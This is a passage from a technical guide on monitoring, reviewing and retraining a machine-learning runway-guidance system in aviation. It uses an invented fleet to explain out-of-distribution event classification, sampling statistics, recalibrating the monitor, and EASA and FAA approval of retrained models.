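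Someone also needs the authority to act on the result. According to EASA, the European FDM amendments include the programme in the responsibilities of the safety manager and the safety review board. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* divides the work more explicitly. The safety manager identifies and assesses problems, then passes them to the managers of the processes concerned, who should act within a reasonable period that reflects the severity. For the runway system, the safety manager could report a pattern at one airport, and the head of flight operations could then tell crews not to use its guidance there.

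The design approval holder should make one named person responsible for reviewing the model. That person shouldn't be the engineer who designed the monitor, since confirming a missed event also means admitting that the monitor failed. The designer should still advise, because their knowledge is valuable, but someone else should close the record. If the operator and the design approval holder disagree about an event, their agreement should keep it open until a safety engineer from each side has looked at the images.

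An operator with three aircraft can't follow the same schedule alone. At 15 approaches a day, it would expect one event every 67 days, so it could learn almost nothing about trends from its own monthly counts. The design approval holder should combine records from all operators and tell each of them what it finds. The small operator would still have to send its data promptly, examine serious events and report local changes. If it has no flight data monitoring (FDM) programme because its aircraft are too light to require one, the approval should state who will do this work.

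The authority can inspect how the organisations reached their decisions, choose some records itself and ask the reviewers to explain them, instead of reading every event. It should choose from all approaches, including unflagged ones, because a sample of confirmed events can only show how well people reviewed the problems they had accepted.

### When a review becomes a formality

Reviewers who see about thirteen false alarms for every genuine event will be tempted to close records quickly. In the invented fleet, the recording threshold produces 729 false alarms and 55 genuine events a year. A reviewer who dismissed every record would be right 93% of the time, so the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of the reviewers' work.

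A better test is for someone outside the review team to place an old confirmed event among the new records once a month, with its date and flight number changed. Reviewers who normally recognise only half of these events would have a 0.02% chance of recognising all 12 in a year. The team must remove the inserted records from the event counts afterwards.

An assessor can also look for signs in the ordinary documents:

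- Reviewers close most records in less time than it takes to view the frames.
- The same explanation, such as "glare, no action", appears for different runways and weather conditions.
- Two people who review the same difficult records independently never disagree.
- The threshold goes up after an alarm, without an analysis of the events that the new value would miss.
- The minutes list the number of alarms but not the number of missing recordings.
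- Actions stay open from one meeting to the next, with no owner or date.

These signs can also appear when the review is sound. Some runways produce the same harmless glare every evening, and an experienced analyst may recognise it in seconds. To check, the assessor can choose ten closed records and ask a different analyst to review them without seeing the original decisions. If the new decisions often differ, the operator should have the rest of that month's records reviewed again and correct the running total.

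## Sorting the events and deciding whether to retrain

Reviewers should classify each confirmed event by its cause before anyone proposes retraining. Confirmation shows only that the input was unlike the training data, and the remedy depends on why. Mechanics can clean a smeared lens, and dispatchers can reschedule a flight that keeps arriving after the sun has dropped below the limit. Only some of the remaining events call for a new model. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that no regulatory guidelines prescribe methods for meeting EASA's objectives, so the procedure below is a proposal for the invented fleet.

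An urgent restriction at one runway shouldn't wait for the classification.

### Four questions in a fixed order

1. Did the camera and software deliver a true picture of the scene? An engineer reruns the saved frames and compares the aircraft with others at the same runway. A fault tends to follow an aircraft from airport to airport, while a strange scene affects every aircraft that meets it. If the picture or the other data were wrong, the event is a sensor or data fault.
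2. Was the approach inside the operational design domain (ODD)? The reviewer repeats the ODD test with the best values now available, such as the visibility at the time of landing instead of a report from half an hour earlier. If the test fails, the flight was outside the declared domain.
3. Do the training data really lack inputs like this one? The reviewer counts the training images taken in similar conditions and looks at the closest ones. If there are plenty of good matches, the event is a false alarm.
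4. Can the ODD's existing parameters describe what is unusual? If they can, the input is inside the domain but poorly covered by training data. If they can't, the domain definition has a gap.

Reviewers check the data first because a wrong height or mixed-up units would invalidate the ODD test. They should still answer the other questions after finding a fault, since a dirty lens and an unfamiliar runway can occur on the same approach.

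Whether an event counts as a fault or an operating condition depends on the ODD. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* includes "system health parameters" in the ODD, which specify whether a system must work despite wear and failed sensors or only when everything is healthy. If the runway system's ODD allowed a thin film of dust on the lens, dusty images would belong in the training set, but if it allowed only a clean lens, they would be evidence that a repair was needed.

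Answering question 3 takes both a count and a look at the pictures. In Issue 02, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the data points in each. In the invented ODD, the expected shares are 30% of frames with concrete runways and 15% of approaches with the sun below 15 degrees. If the two are independent, 4.5% of the 100,000 training images, or 4,500, should show concrete runways in low sun. If only 400 do, that box is poorly covered.

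Such a count covers only the properties that someone listed. *MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues) tested methods for judging whether a data set is complete and representative. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence the answer, and none of the methods could isolate even some of them. It concludes that the results need rigorous expert analysis, so a reviewer must still judge the nearest training images. The trained model's errors can guide the reviewer, because a group of conditions with unusually large errors is a good place to look for missing data.

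| Class | Deciding evidence | Usual action |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or data fault | Follows one aircraft, or the rerun doesn't reproduce the result | Repair the sensor or software |
| Outside the declared domain | Corrected values fail the ODD test | Operating limitation, or a better check of the limit |
| Poorly covered by training data | Inside the ODD, few similar training images | More data and retraining |
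| Gap in the domain definition | Inside the ODD only because a parameter is missing | Revised domain, then perhaps retraining |
| False alarm | Many similar training images | None, or a new threshold if the pattern persists |

Reviewers also need an "undecided" label. If they have to choose one of the five classes, they will tend to file difficult events as false alarms, because false alarms require no further work.

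### What more data can reduce

EASA distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which in machine learning means that the training data doesn't adequately cover the ODD or that the ODD needs refining. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, collection errors and inconsistent labels. Adding suitable training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but some aleatory uncertainty will remain.

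The two halves of the epistemic definition match the classes "poorly covered" and "gap in the domain definition". Sensor noise is aleatory. A cracked lens is harder to classify, because mechanics can fix the problem but more training can't. A flight outside the domain is a separate case, since nobody has claimed that the model works there.

The ensemble formula gives a first indication of the type of uncertainty. The average of the networks' variance estimates mostly reflects aleatory uncertainty, and the disagreement between the networks reflects epistemic uncertainty. Low disagreement doesn't prove that the data are sufficient, though, because the networks may all have the same gap in their training data.

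An experiment on the ground is more convincing. Engineers train trial copies of the model with none, half and all of the new images of a condition, then test them at airports that supplied none of those images. Made-up results might look like this:

| Condition | Error with no new images | With half | With all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete runway in low sun | 12 pixels | 7 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Heavy raindrops on the lens | 12 pixels | 11.5 pixels | 11.5 pixels |

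The concrete runway is a problem of missing data. The raindrops hide the runway's edges, and collecting more images with hidden edges doesn't recover them. EASA wants the applicant to reduce this kind of uncertainty, called aleatory, as far as practical and to assess what remains at system level. Here that could mean putting a rain-repellent coating on the lens and adding a rule that removes the guidance when drops cover too much of the image.

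### A year of events

The invented fleet expects 73 out-of-distribution events a year and records about 55 of them. An invented split might be:

| Class | Events | Recorded events | Distinct causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or data fault | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| Outside the declared domain | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| Poorly covered by training data | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| Gap in the domain definition | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 73 | 55 | 24 |

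The table leaves out another 729 records that were false alarms, because reviewers don't confirm those. A team that trained the model on every flagged record would use 784 records, of which only 35 (4%) show something the model needs to learn.

The recorded column assumes that the monitor detects 75% of the events in each class. A real monitor might detect nearly all smeared lenses but few unfamiliar markings. The records would then overstate the share of events caused by lens problems.

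If most of the 729 false alarms come from one harmless condition, such as frost on the grass, correcting the monitor's reference data for that condition is better than raising the recording threshold, which would make the monitor less sensitive everywhere. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for the scores, raising the threshold from 2.33 to 2.6 would cut false alarms to about 340 and save 65 hours of review a year, at ten minutes per record, but it would also reduce the recorded events from 55 to 48.

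### One airport's new lights

Nine of the 14 recorded gap events come from one airport. On 2 November, the airport starts using new approach lights, rows of bright white LEDs leading to the runway. One row, the crossbar, lies across the approach path 300 metres before the threshold. Controllers turn the lights on in daylight when visibility is below 8 km.

The next night, the ground software finds an approach on which the model's position differs from the satellite fix by 300 metres. The saved frames show why: the model has put the runway's near corners on the crossbar. Guidance based on those corners would lead the aircraft about 16 metres too low. Within the three days allowed for serious events, the head of flight operations tells crews not to use the guidance at this runway while the lights are on. The system keeps recording with the display off, so the evidence continues to grow. After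 two weeks, the logged numbers from all 56 approaches to the runway give this picture:

| Lights | Approaches | Flagged by the monitor | Near corners on the crossbar |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| Off | 36 | 0 | 0 |

The nine events come from seven aircraft, none of which raised similar alarms elsewhere, and rerunning the model on the frames produces the same corners. This makes a camera fault unlikely. No training image shows a lit crossbar, so these aren't false alarms. Every approach passes the ODD test, but the ODD has no parameter for lights, so the reviewers classify the cluster as a gap in the domain definition.

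Poor visibility could also explain the alarms, because the lights come on only when visibility is below 8 km. To check, the reviewers look at the fleet's 260 approaches to other runways in the same visibility during those two weeks. The monitor flagged three of them, close to its ordinary 1% false alarm rate, so visibility alone doesn't explain nine alarms in 20 approaches.

Two of the six wrong positions came from approaches that the monitor did not flag, so reviewers who read only the flagged records would have found four.

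The reviewers now have three options. They can keep the restriction, which affects 20 of the fleet's 2,800 approaches (0.7%) in two weeks. They can exclude lit approach lights from the ODD at every airport. Or they can add the lights to the ODD, collect data and retrain. In this example, the airline learns that twelve more of its airports will install such lights within two years, so the team chooses to extend the ODD and retrain. Keeping the restriction would be sensible if this airport were the only one with them. The restriction stays until an approved version replaces the old model.

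The system needs a way to get the value of the new ODD parameter, "approach lights: none, off or on", during flight. The runway database can list which runways have the lights, but not whether controllers have turned them on. The cautious rule is to treat the lights as on whenever visibility is below 8 km.

The nine event windows contain 1,800 frames, but they all show the same runway. A model trained on them could learn to recognise the hills behind that airport instead of learning to ignore the lights. The team needs pictures from other airports with a crossbar, supplemented by simulated ones. EASA accepts synthetic data to fill gaps, but says the test set should ideally be real data.

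### When retraining is the wrong answer

Training on images from a faulty sensor can conceal the fault. If the model learns to estimate the corners through a smear, its answers will look plausible even though the camera needs cleaning, and they will be less accurate than measurements from a clean camera.

Retraining can also extend the model's use without anyone deciding to extend it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* requires outliers, novelties and data-handling errors to be kept out of training because they are not part of the intended function. It also says that service experience is expected to lead to new ODD parameters or different limits. The team can follow both points by first deciding that lit crossbars belong in the domain, which makes those frames legitimate training data, and only then training on them.

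Some causes disappear too soon for retraining to help. If an airport will restore its runway threshold in six weeks, a new model is unlikely to be ready in time, and a notice to crews solves the problem at once. In other cases the model is correct and the runway database is out of date.

Even a shortage of data may not justify a new model. Suppose the guidance is wrong in 14 of the 28 poorly covered events, and retraining would correct all 14. If the error rate on the other 73,000 approaches rose by 0.02 percentage points, the new model would add about 15 errors and cancel the benefit. Where errors concentrate in one region of the ODD, EASA's Issue 02 mentions architectural changes and limitations as possible mitigations. Limiting use of the guidance on concrete runways in low sun would give the airline less guidance but leave the model's behaviour elsewhere unchanged.

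Retraining is most clearly justified when the cause of the events will last, affects many approaches, and lies inside the intended domain, and when a trial shows that more data helps.

### Labelling the logged images

A logged frame includes the corners the model predicted but not the true corners. Using these predictions as labels would train the next version to repeat the model's errors, including placing corners on the crossbar.

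Software can calculate labels by projecting the runway's surveyed coordinates into the image, using the aircraft's position and attitude. If the 512-pixel image spans 40 degrees, a heading error of 0.2 degrees moves every label sideways by about 2.6 pixels, which is more than the error of a good model. The labels will also be wrong if the airport has moved the threshold and the database still holds the old position. People should therefore check the projected corners against the image, and mark the corners by hand where the two disagree.

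EASA expects the applicant to write, refine and review the labelling requirements, and to set data quality requirements for any supplier that does the labelling. For the new lights, "mark the near end of the runway" would be too vague. The requirement should place the near corners on the painted threshold and never on a row of lights. Two people can label each image independently, without seeing the model's output, and a third can settle disagreements. The size of those disagreements gives an estimate of the aleatory uncertainty that the labels add.

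Labelling every frame has little benefit. If errors stay correlated for about three seconds, a 40-second window holds only about 13 moments worth labelling separately, so the nine windows would supply about 120 labelled images instead of 1,800.

The team must also be able to trace each image back to its event, aircraft, camera, software versions and labeller. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes traceability from raw data to the deployed model as a way for engineers and auditors to find the root causes of anomalies. If the retrained model performs badly at three airports, the team can check whether the images from those airports were labelled by the same person or taken by the same faulty camera.

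### Correcting for how the images were chosen

Any average calculated from the logs has to allow for the way the aircraft chose the images. In the earlier example, the guidance was wrong on 40 of the year's 784 flagged approaches. Suppose reviewers also find 2 errors among the 722 unflagged approaches in the random sample. Simply pooling the two groups gives 42 errors in 1,506 approaches, or 2.8%. But the aircraft kept every flagged approach and only 1 in 100 of the others, so each unflagged approach in the sample represents 100:

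estimated error rate = (40 + 2 × 100) / (784 + 722 × 100) = 240 / 72,984 = 0.33%.

The pooled figure is more than eight times too high. The same weights apply to any other property, such as the share of approaches in low sun. If the aircraft limited repeated recordings from one runway, the weights must also account for that limit.

Developers may give rare conditions a larger share of the training set than they have in service, so that the model has enough examples to learn from. But a training set made only of flagged images contains none of the errors that the monitor missed, so the new model may repeat them. The team should therefore add images from the random sample.

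The random sample also limits how many events the monitor can be missing. The 3/*n* rule used earlier for false alerts applies here too. If reviewers find no missed event in 730 randomly chosen unflagged approaches, they can be 95% confident that the share of all unflagged approaches containing one is below about 0.4%. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/730), or 0.41%. (The invented fleet's yearly sample contains about 722 unflagged approaches, which gives almost the same result.)

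This bound applies to the share of unflagged approaches that contain a missed event. The share of events that the monitor misses could be much higher. The fleet has about 72,200 unflagged approaches a year, and 0.41% of them is 296. Since the monitor records only 55 events, a clean sample would still be compatible with a monitor that misses 296 out of 351 events, or 84%. An applicant who writes that "the miss rate is below 0.4%" has confused the two shares. The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every missed event they see. If they recognise only half, it doubles to 0.8%.

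To show that the monitor misses no more than the expected 18 events a year, reviewers would have to check about 12,000 unflagged approaches and find no missed events, which would take some 2,000 hours. Adding a second sample from approaches that almost triggered a recording is more efficient. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, about 17 of the 18 missed events would have scores between 1 and 2.33, along with only about 10,900 ordinary approaches. A sample of 730 from this band would contain 1.1 missed events on average, compared with 0.2 in a sample of the same size from all unflagged approaches. The original sample is still necessary because a confident error can have a score far below 1.

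### A test set that stays untouched

EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the training set or the validation set, which developers use to compare versions of the model during training. This isn't strict enough for video, so the team should assign each runway entirely to either training or testing, as Dario and colleagues did, before anyone sees how the new model performs. If the airport with the new lights is used for training, the test images must come from other airports with the same lights.

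Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the model, all with a true error rate of 1%, on 3,000 test approaches. Each version should make about 30 errors. If their errors were independent, the luckiest version would make only about 20, and the team would report an error rate of 0.7% without having improved anything. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the effect would be smaller but still present. EASA warns that going back to change the data or the training after the test may invalidate the test set and require a new one. To limit this problem, the team can compare versions on the validation set and use the test set only for the version it intends to submit.

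### Lost performance on old conditions

Training changes parameters that the model also uses for familiar runways. If engineers continue training on the new images alone, the loss function doesn't penalize errors on the original images, so the model's performance on them can get worse. Mixing the new images with the original training set reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, so engineers have to compare the old and new models on the same approaches.

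In the made-up comparison below, an approach counts as an error if any corner is more than five pixels off for a full second. This is stricter than counting only the approaches where the guidance was wrong.

| Condition | Test approaches | Old model's errors | Errors corrected | New errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach lights on | 200 | 60 | 54 | 2 | 8 |
| Asphalt, no lights | 2,000 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
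| Concrete, no lights | 800 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 3,000 | 88 | 61 | 20 | 47 |

Total errors fall from 88 to 47, but the error rate on concrete runways rises from 1% to 2.5%. Sixteen results on concrete changed, 14 of them for the worse. If the two models were equally good on concrete, a split at least that bad would occur by chance only about once in 480 comparisons.

The test also overrepresents lit approaches, which make up 6.7% of it but only 0.7% of approaches in service. Of the other approaches in service, 70% are on asphalt. When the test results are weighted to match these proportions, the old model's error rate is 1.20% and the new model's is 1.43%. The new model would increase the fleet's overall error rate until lit approaches exceeded about 1.6% of the total.

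The team should reject this version and find out why performance on concrete got worse, perhaps because all the new images showed asphalt. It should also repeat the training with different random starting values. EASA asks for an analysis of how such variations, labelling errors and replaced data points affect the result. If performance on concrete drops in only one of five runs, chance is a likely explanation, but if it drops in all five, the data are the more likely cause.

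Small losses are hard to detect. If the new model makes no new errors on 730 replayed approaches, it could still spoil 0.4% of all approaches, or about 300 a year. Ruling out a loss of 0.02 percentage points takes about 15,000 approaches without a new error, which the fleet flies in 75 days. Saving their images as the model receives them would take about 7 TB. People wouldn't have to look at every image, because software can run both models and pick out the approaches on which the two models' corners differ.

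### Recalibrating the monitor

A new model needs a newly calibrated monitor if the monitor uses the model's features, as the Mahalanobis detector does. Suppose one feature had a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10 in the old model, and has a mean of 118 and a standard deviation of 4 in the new one. An unusual frame gives a value of 134, which is 4 standard deviations from the new mean and should raise an alarm. If the aircraft still holds the old statistics, the monitor calculates a distance of only 1.4 standard deviations and raises no alarm. Nothing on board would reveal the mistake, because a correctly calibrated monitor also raises few alarms when few frames are unusual.

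The recalibration should follow a fixed sequence:

1. Freeze the new model.
2. Run the training images through it and calculate the new mean and covariance.
3. Score complete ordinary approaches that played no part in training, and set the thresholds from those scores.
4. Score recorded events from all the classes, kept out of training and calibration, and measure the miss rate.
5. Repeat some of the calculations on the aircraft's computer and compare the results.

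The third step needs more data than the yearly random sample provides. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary approaches would be based on about 7 of the 730 sampled approaches, and the true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 2%. The alert threshold flags 0.1%, so the sample would contain, on average, less than one approach above it. Even 3,000 approaches, or 15 days of flying, would provide only about three.

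Another risk is that once the reference statistics include images with lit crossbars, the monitor will rate such frames as less unusual, even if the new model still handles them badly. The team can limit this risk by adding images to the reference set only when the new model marks their corners correctly, as Guérin and colleagues suggested for fitting monitors in general. Frames of lit runways on which the model still fails should then continue to raise alarms.

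A monitor that measures only brightness, contrast or edges doesn't depend on the model's features, so its scores stay the same after retraining. Its limits may still need to change, because they were set for the old domain. For example, a row of bright LEDs adds edges and highlights, so a monitor whose limits were set on images without LEDs could flag every lit approach that the retrained model handles well.

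## Getting a retrained model approved

A retrained model that passes its tests still needs approval before an airline can install it. The authority approved the old model partly on the basis of assumed event rates, and a year of records may have shown that some of those rates were wrong. The design approval holder therefore updates the safety assessment first, then shows that the new model meets it.

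### Replacing assumed rates with observed ones

For unfamiliar inputs, the central calculation multiplies three numbers:

rate of hazardous guidance = *r* × *m* × *h*

Here *r* is the share of approaches with an out-of-distribution event, *m* is the share of those events in which the monitor does not alert the crew, and *h* is the chance that the guidance is hazardous during an event without an alert.

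The invented fleet has an assumed *r* of 1 in 1,000. Its alert threshold catches 34 of the 73 events expected each year, so *m* is 39/73, or 53%. If *h* is 10%, the product is 5.3 per 100,000 approaches, or about four hazardous approaches a year. The miss rate has to come from the alert threshold because recording an event doesn't warn anyone. The recording threshold misses only 25% of events, so using that figure would make the risk look less than half as large.

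The result has to be compared with a target. Durand and colleagues used a limit of 1 undetected runway in 10,000 approaches. Suppose the fleet applies the same limit to hazardous guidance and reserves a third of it for errors on familiar inputs, such as placing the runway's corners on a parallel taxiway. That leaves 6.7 per 100,000 approaches for unfamiliar inputs, which corresponds to the limit of 1.25 events per 1,000 approaches used earlier to set the review interval.

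Suppose reviewers confirm 75 recorded events in the second year instead of the expected 55. The aircraft record only 75% of events, so the true number is about 100, and *r* rises to 1.37 per 1,000. The product becomes 7.3 per 100,000, which is above the target. An analyst who forgot to correct for the unrecorded events would get 5.5 per 100,000 and wrongly conclude that the target had been met.

Chance could explain part of the increase. A count of 75 is consistent with a long-run average between about 59 and 94, which puts the product between 5.8 and 9.2. The applicant has to show that the system meets its target, so the cautious assumption is that it no longer does.

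The other two factors need updating too, and *h* is easy to get wrong because it covers only events without an alert. Suppose the guidance was hazardous in 7 of 73 events, or roughly 10%, but 6 of the 7 were among the 39 events without an alert. Then *h* is 6/39, or 15%, and the rate is 8.2 per 100,000 instead of 5.1. This can happen when the monitor uses the model's own features, because anything those features fail to represent can cause both a model error and a missed alert.

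### What a clean record can prove

Direct evidence would avoid these three estimates. If the fleet flies for long enough without any hazardous guidance, the rate must be low. The reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule used earlier shows how long that takes. With a true rate *p* per approach, the chance of no failure in *n* independent approaches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ. To reject a rate *p* with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

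*n* = ln(20) / *p*, or about 3 / *p*.

| Rate to rule out | Approaches without a failure | Time for the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 410 years |

Showing a failure rate of no more than 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 approaches if none fail, or about 474,000 (six and a half years' worth) if one does. The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every failure and that future approaches will resemble past ones.

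Four years is a long time to leave a model unchanged. If the airline installs a new version every year, each version collects only 73,000 approaches, and a clean year can only rule out rates above about 1 in 24,000. The holder can argue that the old version's record still counts, but must replay stored approaches through both versions and show that their outputs hardly differ. Pooling records from several airlines that use the same version is more convincing. Ten fleets of this size would collect 300,000 approaches in five months.

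Splitting the risk into three factors doesn't shorten the wait for evidence. With one event per 1,000 approaches, a target of 1 in 100,000 means that at most 1% of events may lead to hazardous guidance without an alert. Showing this takes about 300 events with no such outcome, which again means waiting about four years, because the fleet has 73 events a year. Engineers can shorten the wait by creating events in a simulator or on test flights, but the conclusion then depends on how well those events represent the unexpected situations that crews will meet.

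### From an event record to an airworthiness directive

Some problems are too serious to wait for a new model. The EU's Part 21 provides a process for these in points 21.A.3A and 21.A.3B. For the airport where the model put the runway's near corners on a lit crossbar, it would work like this:

1. The design approval holder collects and analyses reports from service, looking for adverse trends and deficiencies. The fleet's event records are part of this material.
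2. If the holder identifies a possible unsafe condition, it reports this to EASA within the 72-hour limit described earlier.
3. The holder investigates the cause. If the design is deficient, it tells EASA what it found and what it proposes to do. A training set with no lit crossbars should count as a design deficiency, because the data determine how the model behaves.
4. EASA decides whether there is an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft. If so, it must issue an airworthiness directive, which makes the corrective action mandatory.
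5. The holder proposes the action, and EASA approves it. The directive identifies the unsafe condition, the affected aircraft, the required action and the deadline.

A frozen model makes the fourth step simpler, because every aircraft with that version has the same weakness. The airline's own notice to crews is faster than a directive, but binds only that airline. EASA could first forbid using the guidance on runways with lit crossbars, and later lift the restriction for aircraft running an approved new model.

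An out-of-distribution event alone isn't an unsafe condition. EASA's guidance on 21.A.3B covers events that could kill people, cause a "large reduction in safety margins" or overload the crew, unless their probability is within the limit in the certification specifications. EASA classifies a failure that causes a large reduction as Hazardous, and one that causes a significant reduction as Major, which is less severe. The invented fleet's safety assessment treats wrong guidance as Major because it assumes that a crew approaching in daylight can see the runway and will ignore guidance that leads elsewhere.

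| Finding in the records | Unsafe condition? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Frost on the grass triggers dozens of alarms | No | The guidance was correct |
| A smeared lens on one aircraft makes the guidance disappear | Probably not | The crew lost only an advisory function |
| The model uses the crossbar, and every crew ignores the guidance | Probably not, but report it | The assumption about the crew held |
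| The model uses the crossbar, and two crews follow it below 60 metres | Probably | The loss of margin was larger than assumed |
| The monitor raises no alarms on any aircraft after an update | Possibly | *m* is now 100%, so the calculated rate nearly doubles |

In the fourth case, the height error is 16 metres, about the height at which an aircraft normally crosses the runway threshold. An aircraft that stayed on the wrong path would therefore reach the threshold almost at ground level.

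The crew-action field therefore matters more than any score. If crews follow bad guidance, the severity may be Hazardous, and the usual limit for large aeroplanes is then one such failure per 10 million flight hours. The holder couldn't show compliance with that limit by retraining, because it would take centuries to log enough flight hours without a failure. The holder would have to change the system, for example by removing the guidance whenever it disagrees with the satellite position.

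### Minor or major change

Replacing the model changes the approved design, and 21.A.91 classifies such changes as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and every other change is major. An approved design organisation can usually approve its own minor changes, while a major change normally goes to EASA, so the classification affects how long an update takes.

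EASA's guidance on 21.A.91 gives more detailed criteria for systems on large aeroplanes. A change to a system should be classified as major if a failure would be Hazardous or Catastrophic. If a failure would be Major, the change should be classified as major when the applicant shows compliance by a means that EASA hasn't accepted before, when the change affects what pilots see or do, or when it introduces a new type of function.

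Applied to the runway system, these criteria suggest the following:

| Change | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First retraining after approval | Major | EASA hasn't yet accepted a method for it |
| Later retraining by the same method, for conditions already in the operational design domain (ODD) | Minor, if tests show no loss elsewhere | Crews use the system as before |
| Adding lit crossbars to the ODD | Major | Crews get guidance where procedures previously forbade it |
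| Higher alert threshold | Probably major | Crews get fewer warnings |
| New network architecture on a new processor | Major | The software changes deeply |

EASA wrote these criteria for conventional software, and an applicant could misapply one of them to a retrained model. For software at the two highest assurance levels, a change to the code is normally major, except where only a parameter value varies within a range that an earlier approval already verified. This exception does not fit retraining, even if retraining changes only the model's parameters, because nobody has verified a range for each one. The original tests covered one complete set of values, and changing those values produces a different model, even if every new value lies between the old minimum and maximum.

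Under the guidance, a change to level C software is major only if it is deep, such as re-engineering the code for a new processor. Retraining can replace all of a model's learned parameters without touching the code, so it could be classed as either major or minor. The applicant should agree on the classification with EASA before the first approval, because a later disagreement would delay an urgent update.

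### Which tests to repeat

After an ordinary software change, engineers trace the modified lines to the functions that use them and repeat only the tests for those functions. They can't limit testing this way after retraining, because it can alter every parameter and so change how the model performs in conditions absent from the new images, as the earlier results on concrete runways illustrated. EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific aviation directors lists sensitivity to model updates among the ways AI can differ from conventional software.

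| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Update with the observed rates |
| ODD | Review, and trace any new parameter to a requirement |
| New training and test data | Verify before training |
| Accuracy in each condition | Repeat in full on data that played no part in development |
| Robustness to noise, blur and small shifts | Repeat in full |
| Model on the aircraft's computer | Repeat accuracy, timing and memory tests |
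| Monitor thresholds and miss rate | Recalibrate and measure again |
| Camera, display and unchanged code | Reuse, after checking that the interfaces are the same |
| Flight test | Sample old and new conditions |

The test on the aircraft's computer is necessary because engineers often convert a trained model before installing it, for instance by storing its numbers with fewer digits. The converted model may behave differently from the original, whose accuracy was measured on the training computer.

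Durand and colleagues propose managing the data like other design documents, with an engineering change order for each label correction and each batch of new images. A separate quality or certification team would keep the final test set, which the developers would never see. To make a training run reproducible, they would store the data, the initial parameters, the random seeds, the software versions and the training hardware. They argue that certification requires only the finished model and the final test set, because the authority is judging performance, regardless of how the developers achieved it.

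Their argument works for a first approval but is weaker for an update. If the new model does worse on concrete, the team must use the complete training history to find out whether the new images or an unlucky starting value caused it.

### Learned and learning AI

This testing would lose its value if the model kept changing afterwards. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training ends before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change while in use. The runway model is learned AI, and so is any retrained version. An authority can test a fixed version of a learned system, but for learning AI it would also have to assess how the system might later change.

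Durand and colleagues exclude learning in service because the aircraft would then be running an unverified model. According to EASA's comments to Halldale, the agency's proposed rules keep Issue 02's restriction to frozen models.

Another argument against letting each of the 40 aircraft adapt to its own routes is that the airline would soon have 40 different models, whose records could no longer be pooled with confidence. One aircraft makes only 1,825 approaches a year, so collecting 300,000 would take 164 years, and its model would have changed many times in that period.

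The FAA roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, not an accepted means of compliance. An applicant in the United States should ask the FAA which guidance currently applies, and use an issue paper, the FAA's document for settling such questions, to agree on the method for its project. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the two agencies agreed in June to harmonise approval pathways for advanced technologies and to speed up the integration of automated flight deck technologies. The commitments he lists don't mention machine learning, so a team shouldn't assume that one agency will accept an update because the other has.

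### Limits on criticality

Assurance levels depend on whether a software failure could be catastrophic (level A), hazardous (B), major (C) or minor (D). In Issue 02, EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning only if the AI/ML constituent contains no level A or B items. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled training data, only at level D. EASA set these limits because it has limited experience with the guidance in operation and because some of the harder objectives at the highest levels lack means of compliance.

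EASA also doesn't allow items inside the constituent to have a reduced assurance level, so a designer can't build a level B function from two level C networks. In conventional designs, two independent items that back each other up can sometimes each have a lower level than the function they serve. The restriction fits the earlier finding that networks trained on the same data may fail together.

Issue 02, EASA's latest final issue, keeps these limits, although EASA promises to revisit them as experience grows. EASA's comments to Halldale on NPA 2025-07 also describe a deliberate initial limit on criticality. The final text of Issue 03 could change the details, so an applicant should check it before finalizing the design. For the invented fleet, a finding of Hazardous severity would put the model outside what EASA currently accepts, however well the engineers retrained it.

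### The industry standard

The joint EUROCAE and SAE group is writing a standard with a similar limit, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation based on the seventh draft, the first issue covers models up to level C that learned from labelled data and don't adapt in service. The applicant must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, which identifies how each function can fail and how severe the effect would be. If the assessment requires a level above C, the applicant can't use the standard.

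The draft standard would cover ground-based air traffic software up to SWAL 2, the second-highest software assurance level in that field, but EASA's initial policy excludes both SWAL 1 and SWAL 2. A supplier of SWAL 2 software could therefore follow the standard and still fall outside EASA's policy. For equipment on the aircraft, both the draft and the policy go up to level C.

The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A qualified model may still have open problem reports, which list known defects. The runway system's weakness near lit crossbars could be recorded in such a report, with a restriction on use, while engineers prepare the next version. This is only sound if the restriction keeps crews away from the defect, so it wouldn't work for a fault that can appear at any airport.

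The first issue does not cover information security or human factors, so the team will need other standards for them. Both matter for retraining because the data could be poisoned and crews may use a new version differently from the old one.

In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's page, still lists the document as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow by 30 June 2027. A team that submits a retrained model before ED-324 is published can use the draft for ideas, but must agree with the authority on its means of compliance.

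### The first traffic detector

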